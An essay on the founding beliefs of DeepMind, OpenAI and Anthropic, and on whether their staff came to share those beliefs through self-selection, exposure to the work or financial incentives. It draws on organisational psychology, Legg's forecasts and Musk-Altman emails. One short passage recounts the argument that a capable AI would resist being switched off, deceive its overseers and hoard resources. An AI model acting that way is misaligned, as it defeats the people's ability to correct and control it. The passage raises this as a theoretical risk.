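# Founding beliefs of frontier AI labs and the self-selection of staff who share them

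## The founding beliefs and how a workforce comes to share them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. The founders of three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that machines could come to match people at almost any mental task, and that such machines might do enormous harm. Many of the people who joined these labs think so too. Their agreement would be a good deal of evidence for these beliefs if they had each reached them by working on the systems, but much less if they were hired partly because they already held them.

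Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, according to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg. It became Google DeepMind in 2023, when it merged with another Google team. OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and seven other founding researchers and engineers (OpenAI, 2015). Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

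### Four beliefs that can come apart

People often speak of the labs' outlook as one thing. It contains at least four claims:

- AGI is achievable within decades. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can do.
- Scaling is a main road to it: larger networks, more data and more computation will keep producing more capable AI without a wholly new method.
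- AGI could be catastrophic, up to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential (an existential risk).
- Careful people should therefore build it, or be among the first to.

A person can accept some of these beliefs and reject others, even though the "therefore" makes the list look like a chain of reasoning. An engineer might expect AGI within ten years but not worry about it, believing that people will control it as they control other software. A philosopher might think AGI could end humanity but doubt that bigger neural networks will ever lead to it. The philosopher has reason to work on the theory of safe design and little reason to hurry to train the largest model.

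The labs' founders did not all hold these beliefs equally strongly. OpenAI's launch statement said that human-level AI could damage society as much as benefit it, but that its arrival was hard to predict. The statement credited deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with a run of surprising results, but did not claim that larger networks alone would lead to human-level AI. Legg was far more definite about dates. In a 2011 interview he put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the danger seriously enough to lead DeepMind's technical safety team, but he was also fairly optimistic. In 2023 he gave 70% odds that by 2028 researchers would have solved the problem of making such systems behave as intended.

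The claim about who should build AGI divides people most sharply, including those who agree about the risk. Fear of AI can lead a person to join a lab or to protest against one. Anthropic has written its answer into its legal purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. One of them, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had quit Anthropic two months earlier over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

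### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money or careers. Over the years, many effective altruists came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers to humanity, ahead of causes such as global poverty.

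The rationalist community shares many members with effective altruism but is a separate network. It grew up around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it focuses on clear reasoning, including how to weigh evidence, put numbers on uncertainty and notice one's own mistakes. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI before LessWrong existed, so rationalists met the topic early and did not have to reach it by comparing charities. They may have no particular interest in giving money away, and an effective altruist can spend a career on malaria without opening LessWrong.

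Effective altruism and LessWrong could each supply a lab with recruits. Effective altruism gave people a moral reason to choose one job over another. LessWrong gave them a place to argue about AGI when few university departments would, and Legg's 2011 estimate appeared in an interview there. An employer can infer something about a candidate's view of the danger from membership of either community, but much less about whether the candidate believes in scaling or thinks that anyone should be building AGI.

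### Three ways to end up agreeing

Suppose nine in ten of a lab's staff expect AGI within a decade, while only three in ten comparable engineers elsewhere do. How many of the lab's believers already expected it when they joined?

According to the selection explanation, staff already expected AGI soon when they joined. People who held this belief were more likely to apply, get an offer and stay. A new recruit should therefore start with a shorter timeline (an estimate of when AGI will arrive) than an equally skilled friend who took a job at a bank, and a year at the lab should change it little. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to the forecasts of AI researchers as a profession.

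The exposure explanation holds that the recruit and the friend at the bank start with similar views, and that the recruit's view then changes through working with the systems or talking with colleagues. If so, the staff who see the strongest models earliest should change their minds first. Individuals clearly do change their minds in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, had long dismissed predictions like Legg's, but in 2023 both abruptly began to forecast human-level AI within five to twenty years. Neither was a newcomer hired for holding the right opinion, and Bengio had been listed as an adviser to OpenAI since its launch. It matters whether the systems or the colleagues do the persuading, because ten people who adopted a view from the same team leader may have only one observation between them, rather than the ten they would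 have if each had watched a model do something startling.

The incentive explanation makes no assumption about what recruits privately believe when they join. Under this explanation, joining gives them a stake in the founding beliefs through salary, shares, standing among colleagues and the wish to think well of their own work. Their beliefs, or at least what they say, should then grow firmer as the shares gain value and weaken after they sell the shares and leave. The incentives also favor some of the four beliefs more than others. Shareholders in an AI company have a financial reason to think that AGI is near, that scaling works and that the company is right to build. They have a less obvious financial reason to think that the product might kill everyone, although that belief does imply that the product is powerful. People who already fear AGI and work on it anyway have a strong personal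 need to believe that careful people should build it first.

What employees believe on their first morning is an imperfect test of whether a lab's hiring selected for those beliefs. A programmer who was frightened by a public chatbot and applied to Anthropic two years later arrives as a believer, which looks like selection by the company, but earlier exposure to AI produced the belief. Candidates also have a reason to profess beliefs before they are hired. Anthropic reportedly asks applicants in its values interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026, citing Axios). The question screens for people who put the mission above money, but applicants who want the money can also infer from it roughly what to say.

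### Attraction, screening and attrition

The selection explanation has a standard form in organisational psychology. Benjamin Schneider set it out in a 1987 paper, "The People Make the Place", to correct colleagues who explained behaviour at work almost entirely by situational factors such as a firm's structure, technology and groups. Schneider (2020) restated the argument in *People Management in Work Organizations*, writing that an organisation's character depends on the kinds of people it attracts, selects and keeps, so that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different people join them.

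The model rests on people's tendency to like others who resemble them. Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991), in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, follow this tendency through a career. People apply where they expect to find others like themselves (attraction). Current members then prefer applicants who seem similar to them (Schneider called this step "selection"; "screening" avoids confusion with the process as a whole). After a newcomer joins, both sides get to know each other better, and anyone who fits poorly comes under pressure to leave (attrition). Over some years, the workforce grows more alike without anyone changing their mind. Founders have an outsized influence because the first people they hire help to choose the next. Schneider expected organisations full of similar people to become ingrown and slow to adapt.

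At DeepMind, Legg screened job applicants partly by talking to them about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it carried, "to see how they react to it", since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted applicants to be comfortable with the idea, not necessarily to agree with it, but a candidate who thought AGI absurd would presumably have shown it. Such conversations could also change people's views. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg led her to worry about her children's future.

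Believers can leave a lab too, although Schneider's model suggests that doubters leave and believers stay. Coxon left Anthropic because he was too worried to stay. The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, and their departure made that concern less common at OpenAI and concentrated it at Anthropic.

### How the model fares in ordinary firms

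Researchers have tested Schneider's idea on bankers, managers, students and utility workers, with mixed results. The broadest and most favourable finding comes from *Personality and organizations*, in which Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared the personality scores of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that they differed by employer. Some of that difference may reflect occupation rather than employer. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 workers in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found similar personalities clustering in both. Two firms can also differ on average even if personalities vary widely within each, and data from a single point in time cannot show a workforce becoming more alike.

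*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) raised those objections and answered them with measurements repeated over time. Personalities within organisations became more alike, to varying degrees, and hiring contributed most. Attraction did more to make organisations differ from one another.

Other tests of attraction have given the model little support. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, showed students filmed interviews with two imaginary employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and had them accept an offer from one. The two groups differed in only one of the fourteen psychological needs measured, the need for achievement. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. Their values matched those of the firms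 to some extent, but the match disappeared once Billsberry allowed for the kind of work they were seeking. They wanted a type of job, and the particular company hardly mattered. A machine-learning engineer might likewise apply to OpenAI for the type of work. But an employer that tells the public its product might end civilisation gives applicants far more to sort themselves by than a utility company does.

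The evidence is mixed on whether people who differ from their colleagues are more likely to leave. Jackson and colleagues followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies over four years. Executives who differed from their teammates in characteristics such as age, education and career history were more likely to leave, and teams that recruited from inside the firm became more uniform. Schneider's theory, however, is about personality and values rather than background. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, which did measure personality, found no relationship between similarity and turnover.

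Only a study that follows people before, during and after a job can compare the effects of selection and exposure. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, did this with German survey data from 2005 to 2017, separating people who joined an occupation, stayed in it or left. Similar people joined similar occupations, misfits tended to leave, and those who stayed in similar work grew more alike. All three effects were real but tiny. On the paper's scale of personality difference, two people who both stayed in an occupation between 2005 and 2009 differed by 22.85 points on average, while a stayer and a leaver differed by 22.90. Personality, age and gender together explained about 0.3% of the variation in how similar people's new occupations were.

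Sorting by belief at the labs could be much stronger than sorting by extraversion among German workers. Personality is broad, and employers seldom ask about it directly, whereas a belief about AGI is narrow, easy to state in an interview and, at these companies, closely tied to the purpose of the job. But beliefs also change more easily than personality, so some staff may come to share them only after joining. Billsberry mentions Theodore Newcomb's research at an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative homes adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance.

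The general research makes selection at the labs plausible but leaves its size unknown. The rest of the evidence has to come from the history, which must show, separately for each belief and each group of staff, whether the belief came before the experience of working at a lab. Legg's timeline fairly clearly did. By his own account, he settled on it around the turn of the century, years before DeepMind existed, when he was a software engineer who had just read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. His case does not show whether the same is true of the roughly 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, who had joined his internal AGI discussion group by 2023, or of the other three quarters who had not. It is even weaker evidence about the more than 5,000 people on Anthropic's payroll by late 2026, most of whom applied when the company was already famous.

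## DeepMind and the belief in AGI before deep learning, 2000 to 2014

Legg told Patel in a podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him around 2001 that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use the computation and data more valuable, so people would look harder for them. Finding such algorithms would in turn make computation and data more valuable, and investors would pay for more of both. If the trends held, researchers in the 2020s would be able to train models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, which he thought would eventually make AGI possible.

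The argument resembles the scaling belief, with one large difference: Legg expected somebody to discover the right algorithms because the rewards for doing so would keep rising. He did not expect an algorithm he already knew to become AGI if it were made bigger, so his forecast gave a rough date for AGI without specifying the method.

Legg was already working in AI when he read Kurzweil, or had been until shortly before. According to his biography in *Machine super intelligence*, The Lecture List's notice for a talk he gave in 2009, he first worked as a software engineer, mostly at American AI companies. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, and the two later popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", according to TIME. (Legg came up with the phrase in 2002, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.) Legg plainly formed his belief before DeepMind existed, about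 nine years before, but by then he had probably already worked with people who took thinking machines seriously. Even Legg may therefore owe some of his belief to exposure.

In 2003 he started a PhD at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, because he took his prediction seriously. The 2001 date comes from his memory, but his change of career is consistent with it.

Legg also published the forecast on his blog. At the end of 2011 he left it "once again" unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution rises quickly to a peak (the mode) and falls off slowly, so the small chance of very late dates makes the average (the mean) later than the peak. In his LessWrong interview the same year, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts roughly agree about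 the middle, but counting years from 2011, the blog's mode and mean imply a 90% chance by about 2036, fourteen years earlier than the date he gave in the interview.

### A measure of intelligence for any machine

Kurzweil's trends gave Legg a date, but he still needed an account of what it would mean for a machine to be intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to supply one. Marcus Hutter was Legg's doctoral supervisor. They collected well-known informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the features these had in common, and turned the result into a formula. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments:

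Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent: any rule for choosing actions, given everything the agent has observed so far. A person, a chess program and a thermostat all count.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which includes a task. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
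- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.

Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A small improvement in the first adds as much to an agent's score as the same improvement in 1,024 environments like the second. But there are far more complicated environments than simple ones, so an agent that can do only one thing well scores badly.

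The formula let Legg discuss machine intelligence without comparing machines to people. It scores humans like any other agent, and nothing in the definition puts their score near the maximum. On this account, superintelligence is a higher score than ours. Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight (a method called Solomonoff induction), and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Legg studied such agents in his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008). They can learn to behave optimally in many kinds of environment, and no general-purpose agent that runs on a real computer can outperform them.

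This does not mean that anyone can build such a machine. No program can calculate K for every environment, and AIXI would need unlimited computation. The measure also depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to write the shortest program. If chess were a single instruction in that language, it would count as an extremely simple environment, and a chess program would appear highly intelligent. Legg described this to Patel as an unresolved part of the problem. He has since come to see human intelligence, in a world like ours, as the natural reference point.

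By 2008 Legg had used trends to predict a date for AGI and theory to argue that it was possible. He had no working system that looked much like AGI, and he could not have acquired the belief by watching a model do something startling, because no such model existed.

### Legg on the danger

His fear also had a theoretical source, which tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises a recent biography of Hassabis, traces to the end of the thesis. Even without malice, a machine that competently pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. It also has a reason to deceive the people who constrain it and to gather more resources than the task needs.

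In the LessWrong interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year or so after human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate. This was much less precise than his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw "a chicken and egg issue". He said a purely abstract analysis of a human-level AI's safety would be shaky because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work, though he allowed that some theoretical questions were worth studying early. His position is close to the fourth founding belief, that careful people should build AGI, since it implies that anyone who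 wants AGI to be safe must first come close to building it. The argument has a gap, because researchers can study a class of designs and check whether it is safe before anyone builds a system of that class.

Legg was also uneasy about attracting attention to the subject. He thought too few people worried about AI, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

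### A lecture, a summit and a cheque

The fullest account of DeepMind's origins is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (Penguin, 2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. Much of the account therefore depends on Hassabis's memory.

Hassabis and Legg were both researchers at University College London in 2009. Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that they met "at a safety lecture". He told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that a talk Legg gave that year led to the founding of DeepMind. In a video of the talk, Legg explains why superintelligence should arrive around 2030, then smiles as he says that people may not be able to control it. An audience member objects that he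 has offered no remedy. Legg giggles and replies, "How do we stop it?" Mallaby thinks people laugh because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate.

This was probably the talk that Legg gave to the UK Transhumanist Association at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The Lecture List's outline runs from the definition of intelligence through AIXI to the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" People who spent a Saturday afternoon at such a talk were largely self-selected by their interest in the subject. If the lecture did bring Hassabis and Legg together, they connected through a shared interest in AGI and its dangers before there was a company to join.

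Legg also had ties to the people around Yudkowsky. After his PhD he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Hassabis had struggled to find investors, and had come closest with David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought that building AGI meant "finding God's algorithm". So Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass humans. There he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography. Hassabis spoke in San Francisco that August. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he stalled in the middle of his first sentence before managing to say "AGI" aloud.

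Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, which bought about half of DeepMind. Thiel's partner Luke Nosek pushed hardest for the deal. The other partners disliked that the company was in London, and in later rounds they asked what its product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed that they did not understand AGI, which he believed would change every product. Thiel had lost interest by late 2012, when he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on the biography. Founders Fund contributed to the third round but declined to lead it.

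Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent heavily on reducing existential risk, invested in DeepMind after its first funding round, although he is sometimes named with Thiel as one of its original backers. By his own account, his fund skipped the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

DeepMind's first money came through a network of people who already took AGI seriously. That gave the founders a financial reason to state their ambition boldly, since singularity enthusiasts would have had little interest in a modest plan for useful software. But the money probably did not create the ambition. Legg's forecast was nine years old by then, and Mallaby dates Hassabis's obsession with powerful AI to the age of 17. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university if one could have supported the work.

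### Hassabis and Suleyman had other motives

*Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science. He told Mallaby that reality was "screaming" at him to understand it, and he described understanding it as a way of coming closer to what he would call God. He did share one assumption with the singularity enthusiasts, that AGI would be safest if a single group built it. He imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, something like the Manhattan Project. This is a demanding version of the belief that careful people should build AGI first, because it works only if everyone else agrees to join or stay out.

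There is some doubt about how firmly Hassabis believed that AGI was near. Millicosm argues that he never acted as though it were, because someone who expected it soon would have put DeepMind's effort into automated coding rather than quantum chemistry. That argument seems too quick, since Hassabis wanted AGI for the sake of science and so had a reason to do science along the way. He has also said that his estimate of the date has barely moved since 2010. But the objection is fair in one respect, because founders' statements about AGI are easier to collect than evidence of how far the founders acted on them.

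Suleyman came to DeepMind from social work and politics. He left Oxford at nineteen, co-founded a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and then helped start a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. He had no technical training. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother, and tianpan.co reports that Hassabis pitched the company to him over a game of poker. Suleyman wanted technology to improve people's lives soon, and Millicosm describes him as the founder who would talk to nurses and discover that they needed better pagers.

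Millicosm adds that Suleyman never believed in superintelligence of the kind Hassabis described. Yet he pressed harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board when Google moved to buy DeepMind. His history suggests that he wanted strong oversight because of what AI might do to hospitals, jobs or elections. If founders tend to hire people like themselves, as Schneider's model predicts, the people Suleyman was inclined to hire need not have cared about AGI.

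### What Legg's conversations could select for

Legg has said that his conversations with job applicants tested whether they could tolerate the idea of AGI, not whether they believed in it. It is unclear how strongly the applicants who passed believed in AGI.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 expect AGI within a few decades, 50 doubt it but can discuss it calmly, and 30 think it is nonsense. If Legg turned away those 30 and the company hired evenly from the rest, believers would make up about 29% of recruits, up from 20% of applicants. That is a real but modest change, and most of the new staff would still be doubters, whereas an interviewer who demanded agreement would have hired only believers.

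The proportion could be much higher if believers were more likely to apply. This is quite plausible, because DeepMind talked openly about AGI when the term was still on the fringe. Legg also wanted applicants to know what they would be joining, and some who disliked what they heard presumably withdrew.

A test for tolerance also makes the selection and exposure explanations harder to separate. People who can think calmly about a strange idea are easier to persuade of it, so by screening out the scoffers, Legg would have filled the lab with people whom colleagues could later convince. A survey taken some years later could not distinguish these staff from people who had believed from the start, unless somebody had asked what they believed when they arrived. There is no public record of what DeepMind's early applicants believed or of how many Legg turned down.

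Some evidence suggests that in its early years DeepMind could not have been very selective about whether its staff believed AGI was dangerous. Around 2013 Legg hired the lab's first AGI safety researcher, who had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would damage his career. His reluctance also counts against the incentive explanation for that period, since a reputation for worrying about AGI was a professional disadvantage for an ordinary researcher in 2013.

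Hassabis recruited by force of personality. His university friend David Silver, who had joined his failed video game company, Elixir Studios, compared the experience to a Jedi mind trick. Tianpan.co reports that engineers at Elixir learned Hassabis would not accept "no", so they told him that impossible features were possible, which made him more confident still. "You can actually over-inspire people," he said later. The Elixir example concerns a video game, and Hassabis has said that he learned from it, but it shows how a persuasive founder can spread agreement through a company even when nobody held the belief beforehand and no new evidence has arrived.

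### A bet on games and brains

DeepMind's early research was based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns which actions bring rewards. Legg's measure of intelligence also relies on rewards, adding up those that an agent can earn across environments. Hassabis contributed ideas from neuroscience. For his PhD, he had studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region long known to matter for memory, and found that they also struggled to imagine new experiences. He concluded that general intelligence needs an internal model of the world for trying out possible futures.

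Games suited both founders because games come with scores and a program can play them millions of times without harming anyone. In a conversation that Stanford GSB (2026) published, Hassabis called them "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas". Legg had also pointed to games in 2011, when the LessWrong interviewer asked which milestone would put human-level AI within five years. He thought researchers would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply what it learned in one game to another.

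Deep learning arrived partway through this work. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won wide attention with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. DeepMind combined neural networks with reinforcement learning to play old Atari video games. The network received the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error which joystick moves raised the score. Silver, who had left the games industry for a doctorate in reinforcement learning, joined the project. In December 2013 the team showed the system playing Breakout at the field's largest conference. The system met the first half of Legg's milestone on a small scale, but not the second, because the researchers trained a new network for each game.

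DeepMind bet that researchers could find the right learning algorithm by using the brain as a guide and testing the algorithm on harder and harder games. Nobody there was claiming that a much larger version of the Atari network would become AGI. When OpenAI later pursued scale, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged its work as "all brute force and no intelligence", in Mallaby's words. Legg still partly held this view even after large language models had impressed him. He told Patel that such models lacked the kind of memory that lets a person hear a name today and recall it tomorrow, and that fixing this would probably require changing their design.

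In his thesis, Legg had suggested that one could test a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing words in a text, which is close to the task on which companies now train language models. He had also learned from AIXI that a good enough predictor is most of the way to a general agent. Although one of its founders already had the theoretical case for language models, DeepMind spent its first years on Atari games. Its early hiring therefore cannot have selected for the belief that scaling language models leads to AGI.

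### The terms of the Google sale

DeepMind's staff was growing in a field where salaries were rising fast, and Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money in California, which he hated. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, boasted about the company to Larry Page of Google, and Google, Facebook and Musk himself then competed to buy it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed to Hassabis not to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million.

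Hassabis also bargained for some independence from Google. He did not fully trust the company with a technology he thought might become the most powerful in history, so he secured an oversight committee meant to keep its use safe and ethical. He invited Musk to join, partly to soothe hard feelings, and the committee held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis has said that Google also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

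These terms are better evidence of what the founders believed than anything they told investors. A seller who cares only about the price has little reason to ask for an ethics board, and even less to refuse the highest bidder because its chief executive underrates AI. The terms do not seem to have decided the choice of buyer, though. Hassabis wanted the means to build AGI at least as much as he wanted safeguards, and *Book review* concludes that he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

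The safeguards did not last. Musk helped found a rival laboratory in 2015, and by 2026 the committee no longer existed and Google was selling military technology to the government, according to Millicosm. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that August, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research in the ten years after it bought the company in 2014. Before the sale, DeepMind had depended on investors who shared its founders' belief in AGI or enjoyed betting on it. An engineer could now join for a Google salary and interesting research without caring whether AGI was near.

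## OpenAI and the belief in scaling, 2015 to 2020

Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed him. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

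By 24 June Altman had a plan for a project that would "create the first general AI" and use it to give power to individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two others for a five-member board, which would decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

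These messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it. They are better evidence than the founders' later recollections because they were written before there was a company to defend. But Altman wanted money and public support from Musk, who was already worried about Google, so he had a reason to mention Google early.

Three of the four founding beliefs appear in the emails in some form. Altman assumed that somebody would build AGI, thought it dangerous enough to need safety work from the start, and wanted his own group to build it before a company he trusted less. He gave no date, did not argue that AGI was possible, and did not suggest that bigger neural networks would produce it. Neither he nor Musk was an AI researcher. Both had read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than people, so books may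 have shaped their views, as Kurzweil's writing had shaped Legg's.

### Fear of Google

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came about because of a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That July he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to counter Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, so it cannot have been the immediate trigger for OpenAI's founding in 2015.

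Musk and Altman's fear of Google depended on their belief that AGI was possible, since they would not have worried about a rival building it first if they had thought it could not be built. That fear plausibly explains why they started a new lab instead of supporting DeepMind. It turned the view that careful people should build AGI into the view that Musk and Altman should build it before Google did.

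The fear may also have shortened Musk's timeline. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of success might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. Legg, who worked there, had predicted a 50% chance by 2028. In the same email Musk said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so his figure may have been more a precaution than an estimate. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The phrase was hostile, but Hassabis did want a single group to build AGI.

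OpenAI's leaders soon had similar fears about one another. In 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk asked for majority ownership and initial control. Brockman and Sutskever objected that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", under Hassabis or Musk. In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) published in its defence, they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Nearly two years after the launch, two of Altman's closest colleagues were unsure of his motives. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their own decisions.

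At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and pass that control to his children, while Musk presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's account fits awkwardly with his email of November 2015, which suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

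The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the for-profit plans, supported them and sued too late (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). Jurors could therefore find for OpenAI without deciding what anyone had believed in 2015. Several witnesses also had large financial stakes in OpenAI. Brockman acknowledged holding about $30 billion in shares, and Sutskever about $7 billion (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

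### Recruiting with a mission and a pay cut

OpenAI's founders discussed whom their launch announcement would attract. Brockman sent Musk a draft in November 2015 and said it had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote in December that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. In his own draft, he warned readers that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and expressed hope that the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people. This is an example of what Schneider calls attraction.

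In the version that OpenAI published on 11 December, the warning about low pay had become "the work is difficult". That morning Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, and that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at the field's main conference. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he still wanted to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked each recruit for a personal promise to ignore all other offers.

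The founding researchers gave up very different amounts of pay to join OpenAI. By February 2016 each received $275,000 a year and 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 in total, which he thought he could negotiate up to $300,000, so he gave up little or nothing. WIRED reported that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google. The stock made up for some of the lost pay. Brockman estimated that a 0.12% holding might be worth around $750,000 once it could be sold, eight years later.

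Brockman also considered using the pay cut as a test. A researcher at Facebook who earned $800,000 a year was close to accepting, and Brockman asked whether to hold firm and tell him to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Holding firm would screen out the candidates who cared most about money without asking anyone about their motives. Musk answered, "Let's go higher," because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". The fear of DeepMind that had given OpenAI its purpose thus led Musk to weaken one way of selecting people who shared that purpose.

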